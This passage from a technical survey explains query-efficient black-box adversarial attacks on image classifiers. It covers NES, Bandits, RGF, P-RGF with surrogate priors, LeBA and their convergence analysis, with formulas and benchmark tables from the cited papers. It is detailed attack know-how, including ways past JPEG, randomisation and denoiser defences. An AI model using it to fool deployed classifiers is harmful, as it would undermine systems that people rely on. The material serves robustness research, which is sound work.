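*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a theorem that leads to the same formula. It estimates how far an attacker must move to change the label when the perturbation has to stay within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. For a linear classifier, this distance is very likely to be close to r√(d/m) once m is in the hundreds. Setting it equal to e gives m = d(r/e)².

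Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries when the curvature is small. If m is 1% of d, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 500 times r. That is a strong requirement, but they found that their formula gave accurate estimates for the deep networks they tested.

The sign experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, described earlier, gives a rough idea of r/e for real images. A single step with 20% of the signs set correctly and the rest random fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. The random signs cancel out on average, so in the linear model this step makes a fifth of the progress of one with every sign correct. The boundary was therefore within reach of a fifth of the budget for most images. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, an estimate from random directions makes a fifth of the full progress when its cosine is about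 0.2. That takes 0.04d, or about 10,700 directions. This is an upper limit for those images, and many would need far fewer.

The linear model can also be compared with measured attacks by setting r to 0.373, the mean ℓ2 perturbation with which the white-box attack in the ZOO experiments changed the label. An estimate from q directions has a cosine of about √(q/d) with the gradient, so a step of length η covers about η√(q/d) of the distance r, and the attack needs about (r/η)√(d/q) steps.

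In their ℓ2 tests, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES with steps of length 0.3 and 10 queries per step, enough for five directions. The model predicts 288 steps, or about 2,900 queries, and the measured mean was 2,938. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), Cheng, Dong and colleagues ran plain random search with steps of length 2 and 50 directions per step. The model predicts about 14 steps, or 700 queries, for that attack, but the measured mean was 1,309.

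The near-perfect match for NES is partly luck, because the value of r comes from different images and the measured mean excludes the 34.4% of images on which NES failed. Still, both predictions are within a factor of two of the measured means, whereas random search needs hundreds of thousands of queries to guarantee the progress of one true gradient step.

The model also offers a possible reason why the number of queries rose so little from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Those attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.05 per value. A perturbation that uses all of it has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so d(r/e)² becomes (r/ε)², and the dimension cancels. Keeping only the signs of the estimate multiplies this by about 1.6 but does not bring d back, so the predicted query counts differ only because r differs. Chen and colleagues measured a mean white-box distance of 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on ImageNet, which would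 mean 4.3 times as many queries on ImageNet, compared with a measured ratio of 5.0. The comparison is loose because those distances are for untargeted attacks and the NES attacks were targeted.

### The limit for an unknown gradient

NES combines its measurements in a very simple way, by multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging. In *Prior Convictions*, the paper that introduced Bandits, Ilyas and colleagues asked whether a better combination exists. After k measurements, the attacker knows k equations about the gradient g:

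y = Ag

Each row of the matrix A is one of the directions, and y holds the measured slopes. With k far below d, infinitely many gradients satisfy the equations. The least-squares method chooses the shortest of them:

g_LS = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

This is the projection of the gradient onto the space spanned by the measured directions. NES returns Aᵀy, up to a scaling factor. Aᵀy equals the projection when the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, because AAᵀ is then the identity matrix. Random directions in 268,203 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the two estimates should be almost the same.

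Least squares is optimal in two cases. When k equals d and the measurements have normally distributed errors, it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. When k is far below d, it has the smallest variance of any estimate that fits the measurements exactly. If NES is equivalent to least squares, NES is nearly optimal too.

Symmetry gives the same limit. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, no choice of k directions can raise the average squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients above k/d, even if the attacker picks each direction after seeing the slopes along the earlier ones.

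The theorem that links NES to least squares is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. Ilyas and colleagues take the inner product of each estimate with the true gradient g, and prove that, with high probability, the least-squares product exceeds the NES product by at most order √(k/d) · ‖g‖², ignoring logarithmic factors. But the least-squares product is only about (k/d)‖g‖², which is much smaller than this bound. For 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions, they calculate a bound of 5/4 · ‖g‖², which holds for any gradient and any directions because the least-squares product cannot exceed ‖g‖² and the NES product cannot be negative.

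A formula from Cheng and colleagues supports the conclusion better. The squared cosine between the gradient and an average over q random directions is about q/(d + q − 1), compared with q/d for the projection. With 50 directions on Inception-v3, the two differ by about 0.02%. An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient therefore gains almost nothing by combining the slopes more cleverly.

### Two things the attacker knows in advance

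Real gradients are more likely to point in some directions than others, and a gradient prior uses this to get around the limit. If a known direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 with the gradient, measuring the slope along it is as informative as measuring 2,682 random directions. Ilyas and colleagues looked for priors in the attack's earlier steps and in the structure of images.

They first ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. Gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They remained correlated even when a single step had an ℓ2 length of 4, which the researchers describe as a typical perturbation budget for the whole attack. NES therefore throws away useful information when it discards its gradient estimate after each step.

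Reusing old estimates could raise the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients to about 5.3 times what new directions provide alone. The attacker has only a rough estimate of the previous gradient, and its cosine with the new gradient is about 0.9 times its cosine with the previous one, so its squared cosine falls to 0.81 of its former value. If q new directions add q/d at each step, the squared cosine levels off at (q/d)/(1 − 0.81), which gives the factor of 5.3. This calculation assumes that the attacker combines old and new information perfectly. A later section covers the proof for such historical priors.

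The other prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles and replaced every slope in a tile with the tile's average. The averaged gradients still had a fairly high cosine similarity with the originals, even for large tiles. An attacker can therefore search for one value per tile and colour. With 6 × 6-pixel tiles, an Inception-v3 image has about 50 × 50 tiles, so the search has about 7,500 dimensions, about 36 times fewer than without tiles.

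The search can then find only the part of the gradient that is constant within each tile. If this part makes up a share A² of the gradient's squared length, the formula of Cheng and colleagues gives a squared cosine of about A²q/m for q random directions in a search space of m dimensions. Without tiling it would be about q/d, so tiling improves it by a factor of A²d/m, or about 36A² here. Tiling therefore helps if A² is more than 1/36, which is the case when the cosine between the tiled gradient and the original is above about 0.17. Larger tiles reduce both m and A², the same trade-off as in ZOO's bagel example.

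Searching a smaller space instead of the full one helps less when images are small. According to *AutoZOOM*, it reduced queries by 35–40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by at least 95% on ImageNet.

Methods from compressive sensing could recover the gradient from relatively few measurements if a few entries held most of its length. Ilyas and colleagues checked the gradients of 5,000 images, represented as pixels, as wavelets (small localised waves) and along the principal components of the data. The length was spread over many entries in all three representations, so this approach did not work.

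### The Bandits attack

Bandits takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. Here the action is a guess at the gradient's direction. The attack keeps its current guess in a vector v, which it carries over from step to step while it works on one image. With both priors, v has one entry per tile and colour. Starting from v = 0, the attack alternates between improving v and moving the image:

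1. Draw a random vector u of the same size as v, and form the two guesses v + δu and v − δu.
2. Enlarge both guesses to full size by copying each entry to every pixel in its tile.
3. Query the image after a move of length factor μ along each guess, which takes two queries.
4. Move v towards the guess with the higher loss.
5. Move the image along the enlarged v, project it back into the perturbation budget, and keep v for the next round.

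Under ℓ2, the update in step 4 is

v_new = v + η · u · [ L(x + μ(v + δu)) − L(x + μ(v − δu)) ] / (δμ)

where η is the step size for v. Because the moves are small, the fraction is about twice the slope of the loss along u. Each round therefore adds one random direction, weighted by its slope, to everything that v already contains. Under ℓ∞, a different update keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1, and the image moves by the signs of v.

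NES and Bandits divide their queries differently. In the ℓ∞ tests, NES spent 100 queries on each gradient estimate, so an average successful attack took about 17 steps. Bandits moves the image after every two queries, and an average success with both priors took more than 500 steps, each much less certain than a step of NES.

### Results and the contribution of each prior

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 using 10,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries per image. They tested Bandits with both priors and with only the information from earlier steps. The table's mean over all images is calculated from their results, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

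| Norm | Attack | Mean over successes | Failures | Mean on images NES solved | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, earlier steps only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 | 2,730 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 | 1,530 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 5,370 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, earlier steps only | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 | 4,910 |
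| ℓ2 | Bandits, both priors | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 | 3,120 |

On the images NES attacked successfully, Bandits with both priors used 2.5 times fewer queries than NES under ℓ∞ and 2.9 times fewer under ℓ2. The text of *Prior Convictions* gives the ℓ2 figure as five times, which does not match the paper's table.

Reusing information from earlier steps reduced the mean number of queries on those images by 30% under ℓ∞ and 18% under ℓ2. Adding tiles reduced the remaining mean by a further 42% and 59%, respectively. Tiles prevented more failures than the earlier information did under ℓ2, but fewer under ℓ∞. The 30% and 18% reductions can't be attributed to the earlier information alone, because Bandits also differs from NES in how it updates its gradient estimate and how often it changes the image.

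The gain also depends on the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues ran Bandits against VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, with the settings they had chosen for Inception-v3. Under ℓ2, Bandits averaged 594 queries per successful attack, compared with 1,244 for NES, but it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, both attacks average about 2,200. Under ℓ∞, Bandits needed fewer queries per successful attack and failed less often.

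Cheng and colleagues later tested the same attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with a limit of 10,000 queries. They allowed an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 16.4, about four times the typical value given in *Prior Convictions*, so more attacks succeeded. They also ran plain random search (RGF) with and without the image-structure prior, which isolates the prior's effect. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by the mean number of queries in its successful attacks.

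| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 98.4%, 969 |
| Bandits, earlier steps only | 92.4%, 1,560 | 94.0%, 584 | 96.2%, 1,076 |
| Bandits, both priors | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
| RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| RGF with image structure | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |

The image-structure prior reduced RGF's mean query count by 30% on Inception-v3, 50% on VGG-16 and 36% on ResNet-50, and slightly raised its success rate on all three. Bandits with only the information from earlier steps failed more often than NES on all three classifiers, and on ResNet-50 it also needed more queries when it succeeded. Successive gradients are highly correlated, but in this test the Bandits update did not reliably use that correlation to save queries.

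RGF did better than NES on all three classifiers, although the two estimate the gradient in nearly the same way. A likely reason is that RGF compares each new point with the current image, so it needs one query per direction plus one for the image itself, while NES needs two per direction. For 50 directions, RGF needs 51 queries and NES needs 100.

RGF with image structure also had a higher success rate than Bandits with both priors on every classifier. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, it averaged about 990 queries on Inception-v3, compared with about 1,130 for Bandits, and the gap was larger on the other two classifiers. Cheng and colleagues were proposing a rival attack built on RGF, so they had a reason to tune RGF well. Even so, their results suggest that most of the reliable saving in Bandits came from searching over tiles, which an attacker can also do with plain random search.

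## P-RGF: adding a surrogate model's gradient to the estimate

An attacker who has a surrogate model can compute its gradient for the image under attack, which gives a more specific guess at the target model's gradient than image structure can. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues added this guess to plain random search (RGF). Their attack, P-RGF, draws random directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient and recalculates the strength of that bias at every step.

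### Why a pure transfer attack cannot correct itself

A pure transfer attack increases the surrogate's loss and relies on the target's loss rising with it. Let v be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, g the target's true gradient, and a the cosine between them. A small step of length η along v changes the target's loss by about

η · a · ‖g‖

The attacker doesn't know a, because it depends on the target's gradient. If a is negative, the step makes the target more confident in the correct label. If a is close to zero, the step uses up perturbation budget with almost no effect. The surrogate's loss rises in both cases, so the attacker can't use it to detect either problem. Errors in random estimates tend to cancel over many steps, but a surrogate may be wrong in much the same way at every step.

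Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They ran a strong transfer attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ2 budget of 16.4. The attack smooths the surrogate's gradient and adds momentum from earlier steps. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it fooled ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design, on 68.6% of the images, but it fooled four classifiers of other designs on only 44% to 51%.

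SWITCH, described earlier, uses queries to correct for the sign of a. P-RGF also estimates the size of a, which determines how much to rely on the surrogate.

### One step of the attack

Each step of P-RGF on an ImageNet image works as follows:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image x and scale it to length 1. This gives v and takes no queries.
2. Query x and x + σv, where σ is about 0.05. The difference gives the target's slope along v. If the slope is negative, reverse v.
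3. At every tenth step, measure the slopes along 10 random directions to estimate ‖g‖, the length of the target's gradient.
4. Divide the slope along v by ‖g‖ to estimate a.
5. Calculate a weight λ between 0 and 1 from a, the input dimension d and the number of random directions q, which is 50.
6. If λ is 1, take v as the gradient estimate. Otherwise, draw 50 directions u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r, where r is a new random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. Multiply each u by the slope along it and average the results.
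7. Move the image a distance of 2 along the estimate and project it back into the perturbation budget.

Step 3 works because the squared slope along a random direction is ‖g‖²/d on average. The attacker can estimate the gradient's length by multiplying the average squared slope by d and taking the square root. With 10 directions, the typical error is about 22% if the loss is close to linear over these short distances. Cheng and colleagues accept a rough estimate because they need only one number, and they reuse it for ten steps because the gradient's length usually changes slowly.

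A step that uses the surrogate alone takes about three queries: one for the current image, one for the slope along v, and on average one for the gradient's length. A step that also draws random directions takes about 53 queries, slightly more than the 51 that plain RGF takes. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from steps that skip the random directions.

### How much weight the surrogate gets

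Cheng and colleagues choose λ to minimise the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after rescaling the estimate to bring it as close as possible. The best weight depends on a²:

- If a² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2), then λ = 0, and the attack searches only at right angles to v.
- If a² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), then λ = 1, and the attack uses v alone.
- Between these limits, λ = (1 − a²)(a²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2a²dq − a⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1).

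For Inception-v3, where d is 268,203, the limits on a are about 0.0019 and 0.0192. The lower limit is the cosine between a typical random direction and the true gradient. The upper limit corresponds to an angle of 88.9 degrees, so the attack relies entirely on the surrogate's gradient even when it is only about one degree from perpendicular to the true one.

A surrogate gradient that only weakly resembles the true gradient is still useful because random directions are much worse. Fifty random directions have a total squared cosine with the true gradient of about 50/d, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.0137. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.0192 has a squared cosine of 99/d, as much as 99 random directions.

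That explains why the surrogate is worth more than the 50 random queries, but an ideal combination of the two would be worth about 149 directions. P-RGF cannot reach this because of the way it mixes them. The slope along u is

√λ · a‖g‖ + √(1 − λ) · (r·g)

and the attack multiplies the whole slope by u, which contains r. The first part of the slope comes from the surrogate and is the same for every draw. It therefore adds each r to the estimate with the same weight, whether r points uphill or downhill. This noise grows with a, until the best choice is to leave r out.

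An appendix to the 2019 paper gives an alternative that avoids the problem. The attacker makes an ordinary RGF estimate from unbiased directions, scales it to length 1, and takes a weighted average of it and v. The best weight for v is about a/(a + b), where b is the expected cosine of the RGF estimate, here 0.0137. The squared cosine of the average is close to a² + b², so the average keeps nearly all the information in both.

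The table applies both formulas to Inception-v3 with 50 random directions. The last three columns show how many random directions would give the same squared cosine as each estimate.

| Surrogate's cosine a | P-RGF weight λ | Surrogate alone | P-RGF | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 7 | 51 | 57 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 27 | 57 | 77 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 60 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.018 | 0.076 | 87 | 88 | 137 |
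| 0.020 | 1 | 107 | 107 | 157 |

At a cosine of 0.018, P-RGF uses 50 queries but gains only the equivalent of one random direction, while the weighted average gains the equivalent of all 50. In practice, the averaging attack also skips the random directions when the surrogate is good enough. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) sets that attack's cutoff where the surrogate's squared cosine is twice that of the RGF estimate, which is a cosine of about 0.0193, so the two attacks differ only when the surrogate is weak.

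### Results on ordinary classifiers

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF with a ResNet-152 surrogate in the same ℓ2 experiment that produced the RGF figures in the previous section. The table shows success rates and the mean number of queries across successful attacks, with the RGF figures repeated for comparison.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
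| P-RGF, weight fixed at 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, weight fixed at 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| P-RGF, calculated weight | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Weighted average, calculated weight | 97.9%, 735 | 99.7%, 320 | 99.5%, 250 |
| RGF with image structure | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF with image structure | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

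The surrogate's gradient reduced the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. Success rates barely changed, so the comparison is fair. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the reductions were 37%, 40% and 49%.

An attacker without a surrogate could get much of this saving from tiles. On VGG-16, RGF with tiles averaged 372 queries and P-RGF averaged 331. The two priors also overlap, since tiles reduced P-RGF's mean query count by only 12% to 24%, less than half the percentage they saved plain RGF on each classifier.

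Fixed weights did worse mainly because they never reach λ = 1, so every step needs queries for 50 random directions. Dong and colleagues report that RGF took a median of 816 queries on Inception-v3, or 16 steps of 51. A weight fixed at 0.05 reduced the median to 561, or 11 steps, but each step still took 51 queries. The calculated weight reduced it to 320.

A fixed weight can also make the estimate itself worse. By the formula of Cheng and colleagues, if the surrogate's cosine is 0.1, a weight of 0.05 gives the estimate a squared cosine of about 0.0073, compared with 0.01 for the surrogate alone. If the surrogate is useless, a weight of 0.5 makes the random queries half as useful. In the ℓ∞ test on Inception-v3, the attack with a weight of 0.5 succeeded on 85.4% of images using a mean of 1,578 queries, while plain RGF succeeded on 94.4% using a mean of 1,565.

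Cheng and colleagues computed the true gradient during attacks on Inception-v3 and found that the theory's weight gave a higher average cosine than any fixed weight. But the formula covers only one gradient estimate. To predict how many queries a whole attack needs, a researcher would also have to know how the surrogate's cosine changes during the attack.

### The surrogate becomes less useful as the attack proceeds

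Cheng and colleagues found that the average λ and the average cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient both fall as the attack proceeds. The P-RGF estimate kept a higher cosine with the true gradient than the surrogate did, because the random directions captured parts of the true gradient that the surrogate's gradient now missed. Dong and colleagues saw the same decline with the weighted average.

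Neither paper establishes the cause. Possibly both networks learned from the same photographs and so agree best on unaltered ones, and each step moves the image further from their training data. Selection could also contribute. If the attack stops at the first success, the images on which the two models agree drop out early, so the averages for later steps cover only the difficult ones.

The decline means the surrogate saves most on images that are already easy. An attack that succeeds within a few steps may need hardly any random directions, while a long one gradually turns back into random search. The counts reported for ResNet-50 fit this pattern. The surrogate reduced the median by 74%, from 510 queries to 132, but the mean by only 61%, so the mean went from 1.3 times the median with RGF to twice the median with P-RGF.

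### Defended models

Cheng and colleagues also attacked three defences with ℓ2 perturbations. One recompresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, one resizes and pads each image at random, and one uses a neural network to remove perturbations. For these tests, P-RGF used a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient, which transfers better to defended models.

| Attack | JPEG compression | Randomisation | Denoiser |
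|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 41.5%, 3,126 | 19.5%, 3,259 | 50.3%, 3,569 |
| P-RGF | 61.4%, 2,419 | 60.4%, 2,153 | 51.4%, 2,858 |
| RGF with image structure | 70.4%, 2,828 | 54.9%, 2,819 | 83.7%, 2,230 |
| P-RGF with image structure | 81.1%, 2,120 | 82.3%, 1,816 | 89.6%, 1,784 |

Using the surrogate's gradient tripled the success rate against randomisation. A randomised classifier can return different scores for the same image, so subtracting two scores gives a noisy estimate of the slope. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient without this noise, which is probably why the gradient helped.

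Against the denoiser, the surrogate alone raised the success rate by about one percentage point, while tiles raised it by 33. Denoising and JPEG compression both tend to remove fine detail, so more of a perturbation remains when it is made of coarse tiles.

### Combining several surrogates

The 2022 extension moved the weighted average from the appendix to the main text and tested more attacks and models. Its most effective addition was a way to use several surrogates at once.

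To combine several surrogates, Dong and colleagues make the surrogates' gradients perpendicular to one another, measure the target's slope along each resulting direction with one query, and use these slopes to project the target's gradient onto the space the directions span. This can give a better estimate than averaging the surrogates' gradients. Suppose one surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, and another, at right angles to the first, has a cosine of 0. Their average has a squared cosine of 0.005, while the projection has a squared cosine of 0.01, the same as the better surrogate's.

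The table gives P-RGF's mean queries over successes, with the median in brackets. Success rates were at least 98.1% throughout.

| Surrogates | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-152 | 745 (320) | 331 (182) | 265 (132) |
| Inception-v4 | 673 (252) | 350 (184) | 386 (234) |
| Both, averaged | 592 (188) | 290 (132) | 282 (130) |
| Both, projected | 348 (94) | 163 (59) | 151 (70) |
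| Both plus Inception-ResNet-v2, projected | 198 (50) | 93 (40) | 103 (40) |

With three surrogates, the mean number of queries was 61% to 73% lower than with ResNet-v2-152 alone. A surrogate of the same design as the target also helped. Inception-v4 was the better single surrogate against Inception-v3, and ResNet-v2-152 was much better against ResNet-50.

Tiles became a disadvantage once the surrogates were good enough. With three surrogates, adding tiles raised the mean number of queries on Inception-v3 from 198 to 296. Dong and colleagues explain that tiles make random directions more informative, so the calculated weight reaches 1 less often and the attack uses 50 queries for an estimate more often. The weight minimises the estimate's error but does not account for the number of queries.

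On CIFAR-10, the weighted average beat P-RGF more clearly than on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and success rates of at least 99.9%. Against ResNet-50, RGF averaged 460 queries, P-RGF 268 and the weighted average 173. The smaller number of dimensions may explain the clearer advantage. According to the formulas, 50 random directions capture much more of the gradient when there are only 3,072 dimensions, and a surrogate needs a cosine of about 0.177 before P-RGF uses it alone. Some of the surrogates that Ma and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had lower cosines. If the surrogate that Dong and colleagues used was similar, many steps fell in the range where P-RGF wastes some of its queries.

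### Learning from the answers

P-RGF keeps its surrogate fixed, although every query gives information about how the surrogate differs from the target. Yang and colleagues used this information in their Learnable Black-Box Attack (LeBA).

LeBA builds on SimBA, which tries adding a small change to the image, tries subtracting it if that does not help, and keeps whichever version improves the loss. Yang and colleagues favoured changes at pixels where the surrogate's gradient is large, and blurred each change over neighbouring pixels. They also alternated these queries with short runs of the transfer attack described earlier. They call this combination SimBA++.

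LeBA adds training to SimBA++. It records each change Δ together with the target's probability for the correct class before and after, P and P′. Once it has 24 records, it adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce

( gₛ·Δ − γ · (log P′ − log P) )²

where gₛ is the gradient of the surrogate's own log-probability and γ corrects for a difference in scale between the two models. The first term is the change that the surrogate predicts, and the second is the change that the attacker observed in the target. Training therefore corrects the surrogate's gradient in directions the attacker has already tested. A second, less important term pulls the surrogate's probabilities towards the target's.

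Yang and colleagues tested the attacks on the images that Cheng and colleagues had used, with the same budgets and a ResNet-152 surrogate.

| Target | P-RGF with image structure | SimBA++ | LeBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.0%, 637 | 99.2%, 296 | 99.4%, 244 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.3%, 271 | 99.9%, 187 | 99.9%, 179 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 393 | 99.9%, 166 | 99.9%, 146 |
| Inception-v4 | 98.3%, 914 | 98.3%, 420 | 98.7%, 347 |
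| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 93.6%, 1,365 | 95.8%, 555 | 96.6%, 514 |

LeBA used 34% to 63% fewer queries than the version of P-RGF that uses image structure, but SimBA++ already achieved most of that saving. Training the surrogate reduced the mean query count by a further 5% to 18%. The bursts of transfer attack contributed far more. Without them, the attack on Inception-v3 averaged 725 queries instead of 296.

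The surrogate's training carried over to new images. Yang and colleagues froze its parameters after the first 1,000 images and attacked another 1,000. The mean on Inception-v3 was 151 queries, compared with 183 for the original surrogate. On VGG-16 it fell only from 99 to 96. The choice of surrogate also mattered. When VGG-16 was the surrogate against Inception-v3, training did not reduce the mean (338 queries with it, 337 without), although the success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

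*Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (2021) combines the two ideas by approximating the target with a learned linear combination of several surrogates. The attacker learns how to mix existing models instead of retraining one.

### How far the savings generalise

Yang and colleagues also reran RGF and P-RGF with the official code, and the query saving changed sharply on two of the three original target models. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks for the versions that don't use image structure.

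| Target | Original test: RGF → P-RGF | Rerun: RGF → P-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 → 745 (−43%) | 1,314 → 751 (−43%) |
| VGG-16 | 749 → 331 (−56%) | 823 → 686 (−17%) |
| ResNet-50 | 673 → 265 (−61%) | 1,340 → 230 (−83%) |

Both papers list the same architectures, but the rerun used versions that Yang and colleagues had converted to other software. If the converted models or their image processing differed slightly, the match between surrogate and target would have changed too. Whatever the cause, the percentage reduction for one pair of models is a poor predictor of the reduction for another. P-RGF reduced the mean number of queries by 41% on Inception-v4 and 35% on Inception-ResNet-v2, neither of which was a target in the original test.

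The surrogates in these experiments had an unusual advantage because they were trained on the same data as their targets, as *Back in Black* points out for P-RGF. The ImageNet classifiers also all date from 2017 or earlier, so the query counts measure how much surrogates saved against that generation of models. Attacks with a surrogate did best in the 2023 *BlackboxBench* comparison, which supports the general result. But a surrogate is not always necessary. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Square Attack, which uses none, averaged 142 queries on VGG-16, slightly fewer than LeBA.

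## The convergence proof for prior-guided search, and what past gradients add

P-RGF's weighting rule makes one gradient estimate as accurate as possible, but it doesn't bound the number of steps in a whole attack. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues proved such bounds for PRGF, a closely related estimator that also combines a prior with random directions. They then applied the result to an attacker who has no surrogate and reuses the direction of the previous step as the prior. As in the section on random search, f is the function to minimise and L is its smoothness constant.

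### Earlier ways to use a prior

Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, biased random search towards surrogate gradients a year before P-RGF. They draw each random vector from a normal distribution with covariance

Σ = (α/d) · I + ((1 − α)/k) · UUᵀ

The columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the available surrogate gradients, and α is the share of the search that goes to the full space. Setting α = 1 gives plain random search, and setting α = 0 restricts the search to the span of the surrogate gradients. Each estimate uses a pair of queries, as in NES.

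On average, the estimate is the true gradient multiplied by Σ and a positive constant. Because Σ is positive semi-definite, the inner product of this average with the true gradient is never negative, however poor the surrogates are.

The best α is 0 or 1 unless the surrogate's cosine with the true gradient falls in a narrow range. With one surrogate gradient and Inception-v3's 268,203 dimensions, the formulas of Maheswaranathan and colleagues give α = 1 for cosines below 0.0019, α = 0 for cosines above 0.0043, and a mixture in between. Since the cosine is usually unknown, they fixed α at one half in all their experiments and left estimating it during the search, as P-RGF does, to later work.

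They tested the method on general optimisation problems, not on attacks. On random quadratic functions with a deliberately biased gradient as the surrogate, the search descended quickly along the biased gradient at first, then slowed to the pace of random search as the bias came to dominate. P-RGF's surrogates also became less useful as an attack went on.

Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving gradient estimation in evolutionary strategies with past descent directions*, took the prior from the search's earlier gradient estimates. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meier's group chose the estimate with the largest squared cosine and analysed it for linear functions, whose gradient is constant. They also observed that past directions helped less when the steps were larger. The 2021 paper extends their analysis to curved functions and explains that observation.

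### The PRGF estimator

Let p be the prior, scaled to length 1. One PRGF step works as follows:

1. Draw q random directions, make them perpendicular to p and to one another, and scale them to length 1. Call them u₁ to u_q.
2. Measure the slope of f along p and along each uᵢ.
3. Multiply each direction by its slope and add the results:

g = (∇f·p) p + (∇f·u₁) u₁ + … + (∇f·u_q) u_q

4. Move from x to x − g/L.

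The sum g is the projection of the true gradient onto the space A spanned by the prior and the random directions. The rest of the gradient is perpendicular to A, so it contributes nothing to the slope along any unit vector in A. The slope within A is therefore steepest in the direction of g, which makes g the best use of those measurements.

A direction outside A could be better by luck, but the attacker needs the slope along it to choose the step length, and measuring that slope takes another query. The attacker can then add the direction to A and project onto the larger space, which is at least as good.

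P-RGF instead mixes the prior into every random direction before measuring, so each measured slope combines the slope along the prior with the slope along the random direction. For example, suppose the gradient is (2, −3, 6), the prior is (1, 0, 0) and the random direction is (0, 1, 0). With equal weights, P-RGF measures the slope along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The 2 and the −3 nearly cancel, and the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.01. PRGF measures the two slopes separately and gets 0.27. PRGF uses two slopes here instead of one, but with 50 random directions it uses only 51 instead of 50.

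PRGF also needs no weight λ and no estimate of the gradient's length, and it does about as well as the weighted average from the 2019 appendix. PRGF's disadvantage is that it draws random directions at every step, while P-RGF skips them when the surrogate is good enough.

### The lemma

Let D be the squared cosine between the prior and the true gradient. The prior captures a share D of the gradient's squared length. The remaining share, 1 − D, lies in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to the prior, and each random direction captures 1/(d − 1) of it on average. Adding these up gives the central lemma:

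expected C = D + (q/(d − 1)) · (1 − D)

A useless prior has D = 0, which leaves q/(d − 1), slightly more than the q/d of plain random search (RGF). The guaranteed progress per step is therefore never worse than RGF's. However, each step takes one extra query, or 52 instead of 51 when q = 50. An RGF attacker could use that query to try one more random direction, so the prior is worth using only if its cosine is above about 1/√d, or 0.0019 for Inception-v3.

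If D stays above a constant c at every step, the bound for smooth convex functions becomes

expected gap ≤ 2LR² / (c(T + 1))

where R is the distance defined for the random-search bound and T is the number of steps. The dimension has disappeared. With c = 0.0025, for example, the bound allows 400 times as many steps as true gradient descent, whether the image has a thousand values or a million.

But the proof doesn't guarantee that D stays above a constant when the prior comes from a surrogate. Cheng and colleagues call bounding D "usually challenging" for a general prior and leave it to future work. If an attacker trains the surrogate separately from the target, the smoothness and convexity of the target's loss don't constrain how similar its gradient is to the surrogate's.

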